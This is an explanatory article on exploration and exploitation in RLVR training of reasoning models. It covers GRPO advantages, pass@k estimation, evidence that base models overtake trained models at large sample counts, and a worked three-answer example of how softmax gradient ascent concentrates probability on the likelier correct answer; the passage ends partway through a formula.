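# Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning of reasoning models with verifiable rewards

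## How the training works and how exploration is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, for example, the program compares each final answer with the known one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the correct solutions more probable. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, call it the dominant recipe for improving reasoning in language models. Developers relied heavily on it to make reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

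RLVR usually makes a model better at solving a problem on the first attempt, but it also tends to make the attempts more alike, so a tenth or a hundredth attempt helps less than it did before training. This reflects an old tension in reinforcement learning between exploitation (repeating what has already earned reward) and exploration (trying something else in case it turns out better). *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which too much exploration delays learning and too little can leave the learner with a strategy that is better than similar ones but poor overall.

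### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any given problem the model defines a probability distribution over solutions, called the *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete solution that the policy produces during training, including both the reasoning and the final answer. The *base model* is the model before reinforcement learning began. It may already have had other kinds of training, which matters when comparing results between papers.

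The *verifier* is the program that checks a rollout and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For maths, it normally checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward. For code, it runs the generated code against a set of tests.

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published recipe for training language models. Developers of chat models had been using a reward model, a separate neural network that learns to score answers. *Tülu 3* replaced it with a checking function. For two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade school) and MATH (competition level), the function extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference. For instructions with a checkable constraint, each type of constraint had its own function. Others had already done this for maths alone, as the Tülu team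 acknowledged, so *Tülu 3* mainly added the name and a wider range of tasks. The team also tried adding the reward model's score to the verified reward, but this did worse than the verified reward alone.

The training raises the average *success probability* p across the training problems, where p is the chance that one sampled solution to a given problem is correct. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write p as the sum of the probabilities of all the correct solutions to the problem.

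### One GRPO update

Most of the work on exploration in RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as a form of an older algorithm, PPO, that needs fewer computing resources. In PPO, a second network, typically about as large as the model, estimates how much reward to expect, and training compares each rollout's reward with that estimate. GRPO removes the second network and compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same problem.

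An update starts with a group of G rollouts for one problem. Shao and colleagues used 64, and groups of 8 or 16 are common in later work. The verifier scores each rollout. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for every rollout, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group.

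The update then changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lower the probability of tokens in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. A clipping rule limits the change by removing any additional gain from moving a token's probability more than a set fraction, usually 20%, in the favoured direction. In practice, each update covers a batch of many problems. The updated model then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

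Many versions also include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the base model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, while Lochab and colleagues set it to zero. Results from runs with and without the penalty are not always comparable.

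With rewards of 1 and 0 the advantages depend only on how many rollouts in the group are correct. A correct rollout gets the square root of (number wrong / number correct), a formula that *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses to draw attention to rare successes. For a group of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
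| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

When only one of eight attempts succeeds, that success gets seven times the weight that each success gets when seven of the eight succeed. This is good if the success was a real discovery, but a lucky guess gets the same large weight, which is the worry behind the word "spurious" in that paper's title.

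The top and bottom rows matter most for exploration. When all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group adds nothing to the update (apart from the KL penalty, where there is one). The same happens when all eight are right. So the model can fail a problem eight times and learn nothing from it. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the chance of such a group as

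p^G + (1 − p)^G

In a group of eight rollouts, the chance that the answers are all right or all wrong is less than 1% when p, the chance of a correct answer, is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 66% when p is 0.05. With 64 rollouts and p = 0.05, it falls to about 4%, but this takes eight times as many rollouts. In practice, much of the sampling is wasted. Koyluoglu had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 37,970 maths problems eight times each, and on 51.4% of them the answers were all wrong or all right.

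DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, reduces this waste by discarding groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and sampling more problems until the batch is full. Koyluoglu's method predicts which problems will give mixed groups, and it reached the same accuracy as DAPO with about half as many rollouts. Neither method helps with a problem on which p is zero, because the policy never samples a correct rollout for it.

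### Trying varied solutions and staying varied

The usual argument for exploration is that RLVR can only reinforce what the model samples, as Punjwani and Goldblum put it. But papers in this field use "exploration" for two different things, which causes much confusion. It can mean trying varied solutions during training or having a varied policy afterward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) calls these *historical exploration* and *batch exploration*.

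The distinction between variety during training and variety afterwards rarely comes up in classical reinforcement learning. The aim is usually to find the best strategy and then follow it every time, so the learner accepts some loss of reward from varying its actions during training and stops varying them afterwards. Language model users may want the variety to last, because they can sample fifty solutions and keep the one that passes a test.

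Neither kind of exploration guarantees the other, and Song and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial policies. The first produces, in every round, eight copies of whichever answer it has tried least so far, so it eventually tries everything even though the samples in each batch are identical. The second produces the same eight different answers in every round, so each batch is diverse but the policy never finds anything new. Real training runs are less extreme, and Song and colleagues found that the two kinds often support each other. But in their experiments, rewarding answers that had been rare over the whole run barely changed the number of distinct answers in a batch of eight on problems the model had not yet solved (4.86, against 4.81 for plain GRPO). Penalising repeats within the batch raised it to 5.39.

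Punjwani and Goldblum use two separate models, an explorer and a student. The explorer trains with a bonus for novelty. The student then learns from the explorer's correct solutions before training with ordinary RLVR, without the bonus. Because the explorer is never deployed, its behavior can become quite strange without doing harm.

Papers differ in what they mean by exploration. *BODHI* (2026) defines it as access to different correct solutions at test time, which is variety in the finished policy. Deng and colleagues define it as the capacity to discover solutions by trial and error. That sounds like a matter of training, but the measures they treat as standard, pass@k and entropy, describe a model at a single moment. Measuring what a model has tried during a run requires cumulative counts. Song and colleagues track how many problems the model has solved so far and how many distinct answers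 it has given.

### Pass@k

If one sampled solution is correct with probability p, then k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 equals p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, made pass@k a standard metric. One of its example problems had p = 0.005, for which the formula gives a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

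Nobody knows p exactly, so pass@k has to be estimated from samples. The obvious method is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives too low a value on average. The reason is the shape of the curve, which flattens as p grows: an overestimate of p adds less to the result than an equally large underestimate takes away. They proposed this instead:

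pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples from the n that contain no correct sample. If fewer than k samples are wrong, no such set exists and the estimate is 1. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain only wrong samples, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. The obvious method would have given 67%. Chen and colleagues proved that their estimator is right on average for any n of at least k. It assumes independent samples, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k for the estimate to be stable.

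A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over many problems, and people often misjudge how this average behaves. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Model B has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 60.0% |
| 17 | 58.2% | 60.0% |
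| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

On a single attempt, B's success rate is more than ten times A's. With eighteen or more attempts, A solves more problems than B, and with a hundred it solves nearly all of them, while B stays at 60%. This reversal can't be predicted from average accuracy. Putting B's 54% into the formula as if every problem had the same p would give a pass@100 of practically 100%. B is preferable for someone who needs one answer now, and A for someone who can check a hundred candidates automatically.

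The two models would also respond differently to further training. With groups of eight, about a third of either model's groups would be useful, meaning that they contain both right and wrong rollouts. These groups would be spread over all the problems for Model A, but for Model B they would all come from problems that it already solves nine times in ten. The remaining 40% of problems would never give Model B a correct rollout to reinforce, unless training on the other problems changed its behaviour on these.

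At large k, pass@k measures *coverage*, the share of problems that a model can solve within a stated number of samples. However, a model can guess the right answer to a maths problem, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, consider this risk small for code, where a program has to pass every test. They also point out that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would contain a correct solution, so pass@k is only meaningful at practical values of k.

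Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing two models at one fixed temperature partly measures how well that temperature suits each of them.

A more basic limitation is that pass@k does not measure how many different correct solutions a model produces. A model that writes the same correct proof every time scores 100% at every k. During training, a model can stop sampling correct solutions that it used to sample, which is called exploration collapse. This therefore lowers pass@k only once it makes the model less likely to solve some problem. Detecting it earlier requires counting distinct solutions.

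### Token entropy

*Token entropy* is the model's average uncertainty about the next token. At a given position it is

H = −Σ π(t) log π(t)

where π(t) is the probability of token t and the sum runs over the vocabulary; it is zero when the model is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers like it because it is cheap to compute at every training step, with no extra sampling. But it concerns tokens, and a model can hesitate over wording while it always takes the same route to the answer. Lochab and colleagues make this point against methods that try to preserve diversity by keeping entropy up.

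### An early sign in 2024

Shao and colleagues had already encountered the problem in the paper that introduced GRPO. Their reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. To find out why, they sampled repeatedly from the model before and after training and measured both pass@k and the accuracy of majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer as the model's answer. Training improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k.

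For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over many samples will usually go to the wrong answer. If training moves 15 percentage points from the wrong answer to the right one, the vote will usually go to the right answer, but pass@64 will barely change because it was already almost 100%. Shao and colleagues similarly concluded that the gain seemed to come from promoting correct answers that were already among the model's likely outputs "rather than the enhancement of fundamental capabilities". They suspected this was due to their set-up, which used only questions from the earlier instruction training and a simple sampling method.

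Their rewards came from a learned reward model, so this was not strictly RLVR, and they started from a model that had already had instruction training. The flat pass@k also left open whether training could reduce coverage or only failed to increase it. Yue and colleagues later ran the comparison on models trained with verifiable rewards, and the base models overtook the trained ones at large k.

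## Base models that overtake trained models when many attempts are allowed

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that its base model can't, or only makes it more reliable on problems that the base model already solves occasionally. They took published models from before and after training, sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem, and compared the pass@k curves. The paper was runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025.

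### The crossing curves

The maths experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, an open project that had applied GRPO directly to these base models, using GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarding only correct answers. The test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a 30-question competition exam for strong US school students. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were also tested on AIME 2024. For code, the trained models were CodeR1 (7 billion parameters) and DeepCoder-14B. For maths problems with pictures, the experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The code and vision models had other training before reinforcement learning, so for them "base model" means the model just before reinforcement learning began.

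Yue and colleagues sampled all models at temperature 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per solution for maths. They chose this temperature because the base models got worse above 1.0, while the trained models' results barely changed. Base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples. This put the base models at a disadvantage, since without examples they often write badly formatted or nonsensical text.

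The trained models were ahead with only a few attempts, but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME, a trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The code and vision tests showed the same pattern. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a stronger reasoning model from Mistral, and reported that the conclusion held.

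### Six algorithms and a longer run

Published models differ in their data and settings, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms: PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++. They used 2,000 competition problems for training and held out 821 for testing. They sampled eight rollouts per problem and used no KL penalty.

Each algorithm was scored by its "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The idea is that a perfect training method would produce a model that solves on its first attempt every problem the base model solves in 256. The choice of algorithm made little difference. On the held-out problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1% and the trained models' pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, leaving gaps of 41 to 45 points.

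The same results contain a qualification that is easy to miss. At k = 256 the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the held-out problems, and three of them were level with the base model or slightly ahead. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, all six were slightly ahead. At this stage of training there was hardly any crossing. It became clear when the GRPO run continued:

| GRPO training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
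|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, but the next 300 raised pass@1 by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. This pattern fits the title of *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which links diversity collapse to overtraining.

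Two changes to the set-up did not stop the base model from overtaking the trained model. Increasing the group size from eight rollouts to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large k, though that run stopped after 220 steps. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base model.

### Looking behind the averages

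On any single problem, pass@k rises with the success probability p. If training lowered p on none of the problems, average pass@k could not fall at any k. A real crossing therefore proves that the trained model became less likely to solve some problems. It may also have become more likely to solve others, because average pass@k shows only the net change. For example, a model that gains five problems and loses eight has the same average as one that only loses three.

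Yue and colleagues therefore measured the 7B model's accuracy on each Minerva problem and plotted how many problems fell at each level. After training, more problems had accuracies near 100%, fewer had accuracies of 10% or 20%, and more had an accuracy of zero. This explains how average accuracy and the number of unsolved problems can rise together, although a histogram can't show how accuracy changed on any particular problem.

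Comparing lists of solved problems shows whether a trained model solves any that its base model misses. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model, CodeR1, solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 36% chance of missing it in 1,024 attempts, so some of the losses, and the one gain, may be due to chance.

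They also used perplexity to check whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and equals 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty. They sampled 16 solutions from each model for each of two AIME problems. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range of the base model's own solutions, so the trained model was writing the kind of text that the base model readily produces.

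Results on two problems are weak evidence that all of the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide the one that matters. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.8 to every token of a 1,000-token solution except one decisive token, to which it gives one in ten thousand. The perplexity is 1.26, compared with 1.25 without the improbable token.

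Finally, they compared RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k. So training can raise a 7B model's accuracy and coverage together. But the RLVR model had only its own attempts and their scores to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of the same information.

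### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess like that, but some of a base model's rare successes could be luck.

The best evidence against lucky guessing is that the curves also crossed for code, where guessing rarely works. For maths, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the answers were too easy to guess. The base model then had at least one sound solution for five of six hard problems,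 leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

These numbers are small, and soundness is hard to judge. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct is for a problem about the possessions of a town's 900 residents. It sets up the right equation and reaches the right answer, 73, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and uses 805 where the sum is 905. The two errors cancel, so the solution would pass a check of its method but not a line-by-line check.

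*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a metric called CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning before the answer, are correct. The metric otherwise uses the ordinary pass@k estimator. An 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek judged each solution three times, and the paper plots the results for one, two or three favourable verdicts.

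Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again overtook the trained model as k grew. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 version of their paper gives an example of an answer the judge filtered out. In a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced a point, but still reached the correct answer of 480.

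Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and s the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β. On average, rollouts with sound reasoning score (1 − s)(α − β) more than this, and the others score s(α − β) less. GRPO therefore favours sound reasoning on average as long as α is greater than β. For example, if α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the average reward is 0.26. Rollouts with sound reasoning then score 0.64 above it on average, and the others 0.16 below.

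This pressure disappears once every answer in a group is correct. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on many training questions. After 400 steps, typically still only about 70% of its correct answers to these questions came from sound reasoning.

The AIME result weakens the claim that the base model reaches more answers by reasoning, but it covers only one pair of models and two 30-question exams. The new metric made little difference on MATH500 or on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the model's training on maths problems with whole-number answers. Yue and colleagues had found the base model's 9-point lead on Minerva, whose answers are harder to guess.

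The judge is another weak point, because it may accept flawed solutions. Wen and colleagues read cases in which it had rejected all of a model's few correct answers, and they agreed with the rejections, but that check can't catch flaws in solutions the judge accepted. The trained model's solutions are longer, which leaves more room for a flaw to go unnoticed. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 6,908 tokens on AIME 2024 for DAPO-32B and 1,247 for its base model.

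*Beyond Pass@k* addresses lucky guesses without using a judge. Its measure, Cover@τ, counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts are correct. This removes most lucky guesses, but also rare sound solutions. With τ at 5%, a problem that a model properly solves once in fifty attempts counts as unsolved, so Cover@τ measures reliability more than the limit of what a model can do.

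### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses separately. They sampled each model 4,096 or 8,192 times on each maths problem, and 1,024 or 2,048 times on each factual, science, logic or code problem. They then recorded whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither had produced a correct answer. Most of their starting models had already been distilled from a stronger model. Their main test was ProRL, a long training run intended to extend what a model can solve.

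| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceeded gains in every row, but both were small compared with the number of problems the models kept, which was 93% to 99% of those the starting model had solved. Sampling luck would produce roughly equal gains and losses, so it could easily explain 16 gains against 23 losses, but not 48 against 175.

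The paper calls these figures counts of correct completions, but each problem appears only once, so the figures, like pass@k, do not measure exploration collapse within a problem and may greatly understate it.

Large budgets also make guessing a problem again. With 8,192 attempts, the program that picks AIME answers at random would almost certainly hit each one. Benchmarks with answers that are hard to guess are more informative, and losses outnumbered gains on those too. An earlier version of the ProRL model lost 22 of the 272 Minerva problems and gained none, and on 323 LiveCodeBench problems it lost 21 and gained 10.

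The two sides of the debate report different results on code for AceReason-7B and its starting model. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-7B did better on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues found the starting model ahead by one problem on each of two versions with 2,048 attempts. AceReason-7B's lead may disappear between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or the test settings may have differed. A one-problem difference is effectively a tie, so this pair doesn't show the starting model winning.

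Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with supervised training on written solutions and the other with DAPO. With 256 samples per Minerva problem, the supervised version gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the DAPO version gained 12 and lost 34. In another DAPO run, on a distilled 1.5B model, losses on 675 olympiad problems grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while gains fell from 13 to 5.

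### Lower entropy explains part of the loss

A trained model usually has lower token entropy than its base model, so its samples vary less at the same temperature. It might still solve the lost problems if its samples varied more. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better.

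Lower entropy therefore accounts for only part of the loss. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, whether or not the choice there matters, so it can add variety without bringing back a particular line of reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that variety in tokens and variety in final answers can move in opposite directions. DAPO-32B had higher token entropy than its base model (0.29 against 0.18) but much lower entropy in its final answers (0.61 against 1.61). Part of the drop in answer entropy reflects higher accuracy, since a model that always gives the one correct answer has an answer entropy of zero.

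### Is the base model a ceiling?

Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of RLVR models "remain bounded by those of their base models". They explain this by arguing that almost every rollout is text the base model was already likely to produce. Attempts far outside that range are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps pushing the policy back into it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that problems at the edge of a model's ability are the most likely to yield no correct rollout to learn from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise argues that, without outside exploration, ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains.

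Wu and colleagues prove that RLVR can never find a correct solution if the base model gives it a probability of exactly zero. But language models give every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so this condition never holds in practice. A second theorem covers solutions whose probability is below a small threshold ε. It shows that this probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(2ηTK), where η is the step size, T the number of tokens and K the number of updates. Wu and colleagues treat the resulting probability as negligible because ε can be arbitrarily small. This doesn't follow for a fixed threshold, since an exponent of 20 allows growth by a factor of 485 million. The proof also leaves out what a model learns from its successes on other problems, although all problems share the same parameters.

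The experiments also don't show that the base model sets a fixed limit on what training can achieve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training, though these gains were increasingly offset as the model lost the ability to solve other problems. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that forgetting on easier problems can hide progress on hard ones, and that pass@k can rise on unfamiliar tasks, where there is little forgetting.

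The starting model does not always overtake the trained one. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested 15 training recipes on analogy puzzles. The starting model climbed from about 10% with one attempt to 65% with 128, while almost all the trained models stayed near 85% throughout. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), however, the starting model did overtake the trained one. Training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, a drop equivalent to one problem on a 30-question exam.

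Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report a run in which pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as proof that the base model already had the knowledge and that training only sharpened it, by moving probability towards solutions that were already likely. Yue and colleagues had concluded much the same from falling coverage. Pass@256 is a weak test of sharpening if both a rise and a fall count as evidence for it.

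Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A weaker model with varied attempts can score higher at large k even if training taught the other model something useful. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem in 0.6% of attempts, so it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the trained model solves the problem in 60% of attempts, but this doesn't count as a new ability under the pass@k test. On a problem with fifty such steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from less than one in a hundred billion to 8%, which does count as a new ability.

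The few gains that Wu and colleagues examined closely are partly of this kind. On several puzzles where the trained model did better, the base model could already handle the separate parts but rarely combined them correctly. On others, the base model failed mainly because it didn't write its answer in the required format. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues limited their claim to current RLVR in the open-source community, and listed larger-scale training and better exploration among the ways RLVR might go further.

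## A small model with two correct answers: why the likelier one wins

Pass@k depends only on the total probability of a problem's correct solutions, so the comparisons so far can't show whether training concentrates that probability on one of them. We can check this by hand in a model with only three possible answers.

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a problem, A, B and C. Each letter stands for an entire approach, such as algebra or a diagram, so A and B may well end in the same number. A and B are correct and C is wrong. Before training, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, so the success probability p is 0.40 and A is three times as likely as B.

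### Average reward is the same for every split

RLVR trains the policy to maximise its average reward. With a reward of 1 for A and B and 0 for C, the average is the probability of A plus the probability of B. That is 0.40 for the starting policy, and it would also be 0.40 if A and B had 0.20 each, or if A had 0.40 and B had 0. When C has probability 0, the average is 1 however A and B share the probability. Lochab and colleagues state as a theorem that every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers maximises the objective, whether it spreads that probability evenly or repeats a single answer.

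Equal rewards for the two answers can't cause exploration collapse on their own, because a policy that drops B earns no more than one that keeps it. But the reward also does nothing to preserve B, so whether the policy keeps it depends on the sequence of training updates.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. In the example, it gives A 0.75 and B 0.25, keeping the ratio of 3 to 1. The paper proves that, of all fully correct policies, the filtered model is closest to the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence here is 0.92 for the filtered model, 1.06 for an even split and 1.20 for a policy that always gives A. A policy that drops B therefore moves further from the base model than it needs to in order to be fully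 correct.

### One step of training

A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Adding 0.1 to an option's logit multiplies its weight by e^0.1, about 1.105, before the weights are scaled to add to 1. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to how much a small change in it would raise the average reward. For the three-answer model this gives

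change in z_i = step size × p_i × (r_i − p)

The last factor is the advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. It is 0.60 for both A and B. The formula multiplies it by the answer's own probability, so with a step size of 1 the logit of A rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and the logit of B by 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. The logit of C falls by 0.24. These are exact gradients, as if the algorithm had drawn infinitely many rollouts. The table shows one step from the starting policy and one from a policy that is already right 85% of the time.

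| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | B's share of the correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 25.0% |
| One step later | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 22.8% |
| More successful policy | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 17.6% |
| One step later | 0.731 | 0.144 | 0.124 | 16.5% |

In the first case, C loses enough probability for both correct answers to gain, although B's share of the correct total shrinks. In the second case, C has little probability left to lose, and about a fifth of A's 0.031 gain comes from B. A correct answer can therefore lose probability even if it receives the full reward every time.

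Each step changes the logarithm of the ratio of A to B by

step size × (p_A − p_B) × (1 − p)

This is positive whenever A is ahead, so A's lead keeps growing. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more general version of this formula. They argue from it that the objective itself causes the collapse, whatever the exploration strategy or optimisation algorithm, and that collapse is inevitable and exponentially fast.

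### Updates that keep the ratio

The objective alone can't explain why the likelier answer wins, because mirror ascent maximises the same average reward without changing the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. At each step, it picks the policy that maximises average reward minus τ times the divergence from the current policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes policy updates of this kind and notes that the problem has a single solution, an "exponential tilt", which multiplies each probability by exp(r/τ) and then rescales.

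With τ = 1, the starting policy becomes 0.483, 0.161 and 0.356. The update multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same number, so A remains three times as likely as B at this and every later step. The policy approaches the filtered model, with 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. It does not collapse, even though the rewards and the objective are the same as before.

The difference is the factor p_i in the earlier formula, which comes from gradient ascent on softmax logits. Sinha and colleagues' theorem assumes both softmax and gradient ascent, so it doesn't support their claim about every optimisation algorithm. The theorem still matters in practice because language models use softmax and developers train them by gradient ascent.

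The KL penalty that many RLVR runs include works in a similar way, except that it charges for distance from a fixed reference model. If training solved that problem perfectly, the result would be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

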